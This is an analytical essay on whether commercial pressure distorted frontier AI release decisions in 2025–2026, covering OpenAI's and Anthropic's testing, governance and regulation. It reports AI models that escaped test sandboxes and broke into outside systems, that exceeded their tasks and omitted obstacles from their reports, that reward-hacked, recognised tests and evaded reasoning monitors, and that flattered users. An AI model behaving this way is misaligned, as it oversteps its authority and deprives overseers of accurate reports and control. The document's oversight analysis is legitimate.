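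The release dates offer some support for the idea that a lead lets a developer wait longer. In April Anthropic seemed clearly ahead in cybersecurity, and it kept the Mythos class off general sale for nine weeks. Once GPT-6 Astra had closed the gap, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 only ten weeks after Fable 5.1, compared with twelve weeks between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. But by the autumn Anthropic already had safeguards it could adapt for each new version, so it had less reason to wait whatever OpenAI did.

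The June launch suggests the opposite. Anthropic released Fable 5 even though it could probably have waited several more weeks without losing first place. OpenAI did not release GPT-6 Astra until September. Perhaps the safeguards were ready, or perhaps the sales Anthropic would have lost by waiting mattered more than how secure its lead was. The government's restrictions later that month disrupted both companies' plans, which makes the summer dates harder to interpret.

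The year effectively offers only one comparison, between a period with a clear leader and a period with two close rivals. Safeguards, prices and the supply of chips changed at the same time, so although the dates are consistent with competition shortening the wait, we can't tell from them whether it did, or by how many weeks.

### When customers reward caution

Competition can also favour the more careful developer. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei argues that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, and that building safe AI therefore helps Anthropic commercially. He has an interest in saying so, and no public sales data show how much a developer's safety record affects what customers buy.

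The mechanism is plausible, though. In the model used in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams share a market in proportion to their speed, but customers refuse the product of a team caught ignoring safety. An unsafe team that works 1.5 times as fast as a safe rival gets 60 percent of the market instead of half if it isn't caught. Even with no risk of an accident, it gains by ignoring safety only if the chance of being caught is below one in six.

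In the earlier example, a four-week delay cost $0.44 billion in margin. The table compares this with a rough estimate of the margin lost if customers left after an incident, based on Anthropic's third-quarter revenue and the same serving costs.

| Sales lost after an incident | Margin lost | Reduction in the chance of an incident that would justify a four-week delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for three months | $0.72 billion | 61 percentage points |
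| 20% for three months | $2.9 billion | 15 percentage points |
| 20% for a year | $11.6 billion | 4 percentage points |

Anthropic would lose about five percent of its revenue if one of its five largest customers left. A brief loss of that size would rarely justify delaying a release, but a lasting loss of trust could. The incentive to delay depends on customers blaming the developer responsible. If they lose confidence in AI products generally, the careful developer suffers too and gains no advantage over its rival.

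Customers also care more about some dangers than others. A bank will pay for a model that follows instructions and keeps the bank's data private. It gains much less from safeguards that stop a stranger from using the model to attack a hospital, and it may resent them if they interrupt its work. Customer pressure can therefore lead a developer to hold back an unreliable model, but it gives the developer little reason to hold back a reliable one that criminals could misuse.

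## Whether commercial pressure has changed safety judgements

Commercial pressure distorts a release decision if the developer would have decided differently, on the same safety evidence, with less money at stake. Some bad decisions do not meet this definition, such as releasing a dangerous model because the tests were poor or because the developer honestly overestimated the benefit to users. The definition also covers decisions to wait, such as when a company holds back a harmless model to look responsible before a share sale.

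Commercial pressure can lead to an early release by shortening testing, loosening the safety standard, or encouraging a more favourable reading of ambiguous results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has a 20 percent chance of a serious flaw. If the flaw exists, each week of testing has a 50 percent chance of finding it. The developer's standard is to release the model only when the chance of a remaining flaw is below 5 percent.

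| Weeks of testing that found nothing | Chance that the model has the flaw |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 11% |
| 2 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 3.0% |

The developer should test for three weeks. To release two weeks sooner, it could stop after one week and truthfully announce that its tests had found nothing, or it could raise its risk limit from 5 to 12 percent. Users face the same 11 percent risk either way, but outsiders can notice a new limit if the developer publishes its standard.

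A favourable reading of the evidence is harder to notice. After three weeks without a finding, experienced testers might report that the model feels wrong but be unable to say why. Suppose testers have such doubts about 60 percent of flawed models and 20 percent of sound ones. Their doubt triples the odds of a flaw and raises the chance from 3.0 to 8.6 percent, so the developer should wait. If it dismisses the doubt as a matter of taste, it still believes the chance is 3 percent and releases the model on schedule without changing its standard.

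Shorter testing complicates the definition because it changes the evidence. In that case, the decision to examine is the decision to stop testing, and "the same evidence" means what the developer knew when it decided to stop.

### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days (Chivers, 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). It also reported that the tests had become less thorough and that OpenAI was spending less time reducing the risks.

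City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023, but sometimes less than a week for newer models. One current tester called this reckless and said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". Some researchers said OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for dangers such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI replied that it still put safety first, using automated tools and tests of nearly finished models.

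Automation could explain part of the change, since a program can put thousands of prepared questions to a model overnight. But to find as much in one week as in 26, testing would have to run 26 times as fast. That is plausible for prepared questions, but much less so for experts looking for dangers that nobody has listed yet. Testing a nearly finished model also saves time, but the final version may behave differently. The comparison with GPT-4 may be unfair, because GPT-4 was a new generation, and an update to a model that OpenAI has already tested needs less work.

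The press accounts link the shorter tests to competition with Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said of the developers, "they're all in a rush". If that is right, commercial pressure reduced the time for testing. But none of these accounts names a model that OpenAI would have held back after longer tests, so they don't establish that the pressure changed a release decision.

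Testing time can also become too short without anyone deciding to cut it. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its share prospectus that AI systems could help build new models too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them. A developer that kept its tests at the same length would then have to delay finished models, and each delayed model would add to the cost.

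### The GPT-4o update

Two weeks after the Financial Times report, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also encouraged some of their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

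OpenAI described this decision in unusual detail. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update had to pass automated tests, hands-on trials by experienced staff and safety checks. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users.

The automated tests looked good, and users in the A/B test liked the update. Some expert testers, however, said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but updates did not have to pass a test for it before launch. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the favourable results and launched the update because the users liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". It completed the rollout on 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began to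 restore the old version the next day.

This is the clearest documented case of a favourable reading. The A/B result was poor evidence about sycophancy, because people who enjoy flattery will give a flattering model good ratings. If users approve of a sycophantic model at least as often as a sound one, their approval is no evidence that the model is sound. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals. It believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. If OpenAI is right, the same kind of rating helped cause the flaw and then counted in favour of releasing the model.

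OpenAI doesn't mention revenue or competition in its explanation. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* concludes that the company released the update prematurely. It quotes Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, who said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback from users. Her explanation points to a technical mistake that a nonprofit relying on the same tests could also have made.

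Money may still have played an indirect part. A company that sells subscriptions needs people to keep using its product, so user approval is a measure of commercial success as well as quality. If staff treat approval as the best evidence that a model is good, they will tend to choose what sells, even if nobody mentions sales. The published account doesn't show whether OpenAI relied on approval because of the money, which would be a distortion, or simply trusted numbers more than impressions, which would be an ordinary error.

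OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It could undo most of the damage by restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. A developer could not undo the damage this way after releasing a model that helped attackers find software flaws, because the attackers would still know about the flaws.

### Standards that depend on rivals

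OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's safety rules, dates from 15 April 2025, between the report on shorter tests and the GPT-4o update. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The company also said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets four conditions for this. The company would

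- confirm that the risks had really changed,
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly,
- judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and
- keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

A developer that cared only about safety might want such a clause. Suppose waiting a week would prevent $400 million of harm, but only $40 million once attackers can use a rival's model instead. If the week costs $111 million in lost margin, as in the earlier four-week example, waiting makes sense before the rival's release but not afterwards, even for a developer that bears all the harm itself.

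But the rival's release also takes customers from OpenAI, so the company would have to judge whether the four conditions were met just when waiting had become more expensive. If every developer has such a clause, a single careless release can lead the others to relax their rules in turn, and each can truthfully say that it added little to the danger.

OpenAI does not seem to have used the clause by December 2026. When its GPT-6 Astra crossed the framework's highest threshold for cybersecurity in September, the company required stronger safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Anthropic protected its comparable models too, so OpenAI had little reason to invoke the clause in response to its main rival. It would have more reason to do so if the rival model were equally capable but open-weight, because nobody could enforce that model's safeguards. If OpenAI did invoke the clause, one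 way to judge whether money had distorted the decision would be to ask whether it would have relaxed its rules for an equally dangerous model that took none of its customers.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor reported that the company had eased its restrictions to avoid slowing development.

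Anthropic's later statements suggest how it would defend the new rule. NDTV Profit reports that the company warned investors that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar safety measures, which would leave risks that its own approach could not remove. According to thezvi, the filing also makes clear that Anthropic would slow development only if the rest of the industry did too. The racing models described earlier give this reasoning some support, since one company slowing down alone reduces the danger much less in them than all companies slowing down together.

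The same filing contains evidence of a commercial motive. As thezvi reads it, Anthropic plans to use AI to improve its own AI and says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't, while playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. However, a prospectus is a poor guide to that willingness because it is meant to sell shares and warn buyers about risks, which gives a company reason to sound like an ordinary business.

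The two motives are hard to separate because a company that wanted only to protect its revenue would drop the unconditional pledge to pause, and so might one that wanted only to reduce the danger. When a rival is close behind, a pause does less good, as noted earlier, and probably loses Anthropic more customers. Still, a promise to pause matters most when pausing is expensive, and the new version removes the promise in many of those cases.

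Anthropic does not appear to have made a release since February that the old pledge would have prevented. It restricted Mythos Preview two months later, although its framework did not require it to. The change therefore shows that competition affected the rule, but it does not yet show that competition affected a release.

### Pauses in training

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested escaped a closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then interrupted its work several times.

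| Announced | What OpenAI stopped | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | Some training of its latest models for two weeks, and the start of its largest planned training run | The large run started on 28 August |
| 25 September | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Training resumed on 1 October without internet access |
| 28 September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |

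OpenAI's August changes included a decision to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 percent. If the monitoring shares a fixed number of chips with other work, about 17 percent less of that work can be done. While chips are scarce, this could reduce the work done over a year by more than a pause of a week or two would.

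The September pause followed a second, smaller incident on 20 September, when a model in training reached a public chatbot from an environment that was supposed to be offline. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed training after an 11-day pause. During the pause, it let AI agents attack its research systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* adds that the agents found weaknesses in almost every remaining service that connected these systems to the outside. The company fixed the weaknesses and cut off internet access during training until it has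 adequate safeguards. These repairs suggest that the pause was not just for show.

The pause would have cost OpenAI about $174 million in margin if it delayed the next release by the full 11 days and each week of delay cost as much as in the example built on Anthropic's revenue. The true figure is uncertain and may be lower, since a company can use some of the time to prepare a launch and some of the chips to serve customers.

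These pauses are limited evidence against the idea that commercial pressure always overrides safety concerns. OpenAI's models had already caused harm in public, and the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Another breach could have been expensive, so a developer that cared only about profit might also have paused. The pauses were also to training, so they delayed releases only indirectly.

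After its models broke into outside organisations during tests, Anthropic also halted some cybersecurity tests and paused higher-risk training for several weeks. It announced these measures on 31 August. The pause may have slowed the development of later models, but Anthropic released Fable 5.1 the day after the announcement and kept launching new models every few weeks.

Even less is known about Meta. In September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He also implied that the industry did not need to slow down, and the delay helped him argue that companies could restrain themselves. Meta does not seem to have published the test results behind the decision or what the delay cost.

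### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence of restraint, because the company gave up a product it had planned to sell within weeks. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision on 28 September, one day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model for safety reasons.

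The model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety tests. It sometimes went beyond its task without asking and did not always report accurately what it had done. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. But the model had also become less likely to give up on difficult work, according to Mint. Customers would value that persistence, though it may also make a model more inclined to take steps that nobody has authorised.

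OpenAI read these results unfavourably, although the model was better in some respects and only slightly below the standard in others. The decision also fits the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o update to let behavioural problems block a launch.

The next version came out on 17 November, 17 to 47 days after the shelved model was due in October. At $111 million a week, the delay cost between $270 million and $745 million in margin, though the real cost was probably lower because an incremental update adds less revenue than the new model in that example. If a fifth of sales disappeared for three months after an incident, the lost margin would be $2.9 billion, according to an earlier estimate. On those figures, shelving the model paid for itself if it reduced the chance of such an incident by 9 to 26 percentage points. After the summer's breaches, OpenAI's managers could reasonably have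 expected a reduction of that size.

The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 would be stronger evidence if GPT-6.2 Astra had clearly corrected the earlier model's faults, but the results are mixed. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (how well a model acts on human intentions) but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of how it reported its work, so it released GPT-6.2 with a weakness in the same area.

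This could mean that OpenAI had relaxed its standard. When it released GPT-6.2, it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was days from its market debut (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). It could also mean that the fault was milder than in GPT-6.1, or that OpenAI had better protection against its effects. The summary that thezvi quotes compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, not with the shelved GPT-6.1, so it doesn't show how much the fault had shrunk.

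An outside test favours the second explanation. The startup Gray Swan measured reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting gaps in a test instead of doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8 percent of cases across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate in the comparison, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1 percent, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8 percent. But cheating on a task is a different fault from leaving obstacles out of a report, so a low rate of one doesn't rule out the other.

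Test results are less reliable for models that recognise when they are being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A model may behave well in a test but differently in actual use, which gives the developer more room to interpret a good result as it prefers.

OpenAI had to choose how to interpret conflicting results from biology tests. Its own tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while Sequitur Research, an outside tester, found large improvements, and SecureBio, another tester, found both gains and losses. OpenAI rated the model High for biological and chemical dangers, one level below Critical. thezvi doubts that the model deserved a Critical rating but isn't confident, and suspects that it may have held back in the tests. The rating probably mattered less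 than it might have, because OpenAI had already rated the model Critical for cybersecurity and applied its strongest safeguards.

On other questions, OpenAI chose the rating that brought it more restrictions. In August it said only that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It then gathered more evidence and confirmed the rating two days before releasing the model. It also rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for the ability to improve AI systems, the first time it had released a model at that level. A developer that wanted to avoid the cost of safeguards would have preferred lower ratings. But a high rating also advertises the model's capabilities, so OpenAI stood to gain something from these decisions.

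OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published a day after the launch, cites the training pause and GPT-6.1 Astra as examples of how the company paces its releases. It also says that new requirements, such as stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, slow releases down. This is plausible, but OpenAI had just released two Astra models within 11 weeks.

### How the cases compare

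No case clearly meets the definition of distortion, because each lacks evidence that the developer would have decided differently with less money at stake.

| Case | Possible route | Verdict | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter tests at OpenAI | Less time | Consistent with distortion | A danger that longer tests would have found before release |
| GPT-4o update | Favourable reading | Consistent with distortion | Internal discussion of growth or rivals before the launch |
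| OpenAI's rival-release clause | Looser standard | No distorted decision so far | A case in which OpenAI used the clause |
| Anthropic's dropped pledge | Looser standard | Comes closest, but for a rule and not a release | A release that the old pledge would have prevented |
| OpenAI's training pauses | None | Count weakly against distortion | A similar pause without a public incident |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | None | Counts against distortion | Proof that OpenAI expected to lose money by waiting |
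| GPT-6.2 Astra | Looser standard or favourable reading | Slight evidence of distortion | The same tests for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 |
| Anthropic's pause and Meta's delay | None | Too little known | Test results and the length of each delay |

The list is also a biased sample of all release decisions. Suppose that money leads developers to release ten models early, and that safety concerns lead them to delay five others at a cost. Most early releases cause no visible harm, so outsiders may learn of only two. Developers like to announce their own caution, so outsiders may learn of four of the five delays. They would then count twice as many delays as early releases, when there were actually twice as many early releases as delays.

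Critics also select their cases. A failed launch attracts attention, and people may blame greed for a mistake that had other causes. Few people write about an ordinary update that a developer tested properly and released on time, so both lists leave out the most common kind of decision.

The most useful evidence would be near-misses, in which safety staff persuaded managers to delay a release, or objected and were overruled but nothing went wrong. Usually only employees know about these cases. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety and alignment, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they said the company had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said he was told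 that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations.

OpenAI denied this and said the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. It also said it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right. If the former employees are right, OpenAI punished the kind of contact through which near-misses become known. Even if OpenAI is right, the dismissals may have made its remaining staff more careful about what they say, as the three warned.

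## Rules meant to keep revenue out of the release decision

Employees who think a release is premature can object, but they rarely have the authority to stop it. A rule that keeps revenue out of the decision has to give that authority to someone who knows enough to use it and has little to lose if the release is delayed.

### Anthropic's board, trust and founders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh other interests alongside shareholders' returns. The cover of its S-1 lists these as the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors may therefore delay a profitable model for safety reasons, but they don't have to. Delaware law, which governs the company, protects their decision if it is informed and disinterested and a person of sound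 judgement could approve it. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, so a hospital attacked by criminals using the model would need some other legal claim.

Several groups have a say over the company:

| Group | How it could stop a release | What stopping it would cost the group |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Decide not to launch | Sales, and possibly the value of their shares |
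| Board of directors | Instruct or replace the chief executive | Depends on each director's shares |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Replace the directors it elects, who form a majority | Nothing directly, since trustees are meant to have no financial stake |
| Seven co-founders | Elect the other directors and decide general shareholder votes | Possibly the value of their shares |
| Public shareholders | No direct way, because the founders can outvote them | – |

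The trust has the least to lose. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes it as five independent trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. But NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot itself dismiss the chief executive. It would have to persuade or replace its directors, who would then have to overrule the managers. That could settle a long conflict over safety, but it is too slow for a dispute about next week's launch. The trustees also don't run the company, so they depend on others to tell them when a test result is in doubt. thezvi calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

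The founders have more direct power. Through a jointly owned company, they hold a Class F share with 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the share, so four of the seven can decide. According to thezvi, the founders can also overrule the trust if they act together with employees, who have a special class of voting shares. The trust can therefore restrain the founders only while enough founders or employees accept it.

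The Class F share pays nothing, but the founders also own ordinary shares. Dario Amodei's roughly 245 million shares were worth about $20 billion at the offering price of $83. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the company's leaders have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity. If the share price fell by 10 percent, Amodei would lose about $0.4 billion of what he plans to keep, and the charities would lose about $1.6 billion. The pledge reduces his personal stake in the share price, but he still has a reason to protect it for the charities' sake.

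Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names its members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. In the drug industry, regulators decide whether a product is safe enough to sell, whereas this committee has to rely largely on Anthropic's own tests.

### What Anthropic told investors

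NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told investors it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. It said it could not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate or that it would correctly identify which abilities to restrict. It also warned that its public-benefit purpose might lead it to delay or abandon business opportunities, and that its governance could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests, even in the long term.

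However, Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report that Anthropic also said new models drive customers' usage and therefore its revenue. It called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases inherent to staying at the frontier. It also said that the return on its safety spending was unclear, and that safety competes with computing power and staff for limited funds. In one sample week in July, safety work accounted for about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research.

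These warnings make it legally safer for Anthropic to delay a release, because a shareholder who bought after reading that the company might delay products for safety can hardly claim later that it hid the possibility. They don't show how Anthropic would decide in a particular case.

Anthropic warns in its S-1 filing that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline as a result" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Less clear measurements give managers more room to interpret the results favourably.

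### After the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at an expected valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The offering was first reported at $81.3 billion and grew to $93.5 billion when the banks managing it exercised an option to buy more shares. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of this, and another $26.0 billion from selling shares without ordinary voting rights to technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA (Anthropic, 2026).

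This money gives Anthropic less reason to release a doubtful model early to pay its bills. Together with the cash and short-term investments Anthropic already had in September, it came to about $250 billion before fees, more than three times the commitments due within a year. It covers a smaller share of the full $895.4 billion of longer commitments, and Augment notes that Anthropic estimated another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments.

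The listing adds pressure through the share price. A 1 percent fall would cut market value by about $15 billion, 34 times the margin lost in the earlier four-week delay example. Investors might react that strongly if they took the delay as a sign of slower growth. Before the listing, the price changed mainly when Anthropic raised money. It now changes every trading day, so employees who hold shares can see within minutes how investors react to a postponement. Wang and Soni cite analysts and experts who doubt that any leading developer would slow down when each release can change its valuation.

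*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an online essay, asks who could still make a listed Anthropic delay its next training run. It rules out the company's own scaling policy, customers, computing suppliers and public shareholders, leaving only the trust. This underrates the founders, whose votes protect managers from a shareholder revolt and so let them accept a lower share price.

But the same votes also block shareholders who want more caution. The Straits Times reports that Meta resisted shareholder proposals on children's safety for years, and in August agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the matter. The listing does give more shareholders the right to sue over the balance between profit and public benefit. Delaware law normally requires them to hold 2 percent of a company's shares, but $2 million worth is enough if the company is listed. They could sue over too little safety or too little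 profit.

OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls it. OpenAI's written terms are stricter on safety than Anthropic's, although Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) treats Anthropic's legal status as the more important of the two arrangements. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that its directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on safety and security questions. A committee of the foundation can halt a release.

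This rule formally excludes revenue from the decision, but someone still has to decide when a commercial question is also a safety question. Nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the time of the restructuring, so mostly the same people heard about sales and judged the safety risks.

### Outside evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei promised that outside evaluators would work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that testing a finished model is not enough, because some dangers arise earlier, during training or internal use, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model.

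Anthropic first chose Faculty, an AI company owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic also gave access in October to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and will publish its risk assessments.

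OpenAI named four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November:

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
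| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect faults such as deception | A six-week pilot |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Mowshowitz (2026) says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this is less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Any record of overruled objections would most likely be in those messages. Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI confirms it or they can establish it independently, though they may report that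 OpenAI declined to confirm something.

The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their conclusions and what they published, but it could still approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it asked only to remove confidential information and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

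The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows why it is difficult for evaluators to be independent even when the company can't veto their report. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, and received a more complete set of records only on their last visit. They stood by their findings but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders had influenced how they wrote and edited the report. An evaluator that needs the company's permission to return has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody asks it to.

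The size of METR's team at Anthropic is another limit. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the team's six members cannot audit a frontier developer, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

Embedded evaluators could still make a favourable reading harder to hide by reporting testers' doubts that managers had dismissed. They could also reveal that a developer had shortened its tests. But none of the published arrangements gives them the power to stop a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. OpenAI's next Astra model may also be on sale before Apollo reports, because Apollo's four months end in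 March 2027 and the last two Astra models came out only 11 weeks apart.

### What governments can require

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September, leading developers promised to use independent auditors or evaluators. The one-page accord does not explain how the reviews should work. It is voluntary, so a developer that ignored it would risk only embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

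The new laws go further, though most don't let an official refuse a release:

- **New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.
- **Illinois's SB 315** requires annual audits from 2028. Auditors could find that a developer had departed from its own rules, but usually only after the launch. Anthropic brought out four versions of its Mythos class in seven months of 2026.
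- **The EU's AI Act** requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models, impose fines and have a model restricted or withdrawn in the EU.

The $3 million New York penalty is too small to change a release date. In the four-week example, delay loses the developer $111 million in margin a week, so releasing on time would earn back the penalty in about four and a half hours.

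The EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026 was $35 billion, according to thezvi, and 3 percent of that is about $1.05 billion. If *f* is the fine, *π* the chance of having to pay it and *G* the gain from releasing early, the fine deters a developer that considers only money if

*π* × *f* > *G*

The table applies this to a release four weeks early, using the earlier estimates of lost revenue less serving costs.

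| What happens to the revenue window | Gain from releasing four weeks early | Chance of the full fine that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| It closes on a fixed date | $0.44 billion | 42% |
| It closes on a fixed date, and the weekly amount falls steadily | $0.82 billion | 78% |
| It moves by two weeks | $0.23 billion | 22% |

These are high probabilities for a maximum fine. The Commission would have to discover the breach, prove it and choose the largest penalty. The law also bases the maximum on turnover in the previous financial year, which matters for a company growing this fast. A fine imposed in 2026 would be based on Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion, so the maximum would be about $138 million, roughly nine days of the margin in the example. A fine imposed in 2027 would be based on revenue for all of 2026. ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa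 con los resultados* (2026) reports that this had already reached $33.2 billion by September, so the maximum will be at least $1 billion.

Withdrawal from the EU market could cost as much as a fine. Customers outside the United States brought in 28 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. If all of them were in the EU, losing them for the 26-week window in the example would cost about $0.8 billion. The actual loss would be lower because many of them are elsewhere.

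Fines also apply only when a developer breaks the law. A developer that releases a model after reading ambiguous evidence too favourably may have followed every procedure the law requires. The laws therefore work better against missing tests and broken promises, which leave a record, than against a published standard that was too loose from the start.

### Liability and insurance

Liability would change the developer's incentives rather than subject its decision to review. If courts made developers pay for more of the harm their models cause, delaying a release would more often be the more profitable choice. Legal pressure is already growing. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The court has not yet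 decided whether that is true.

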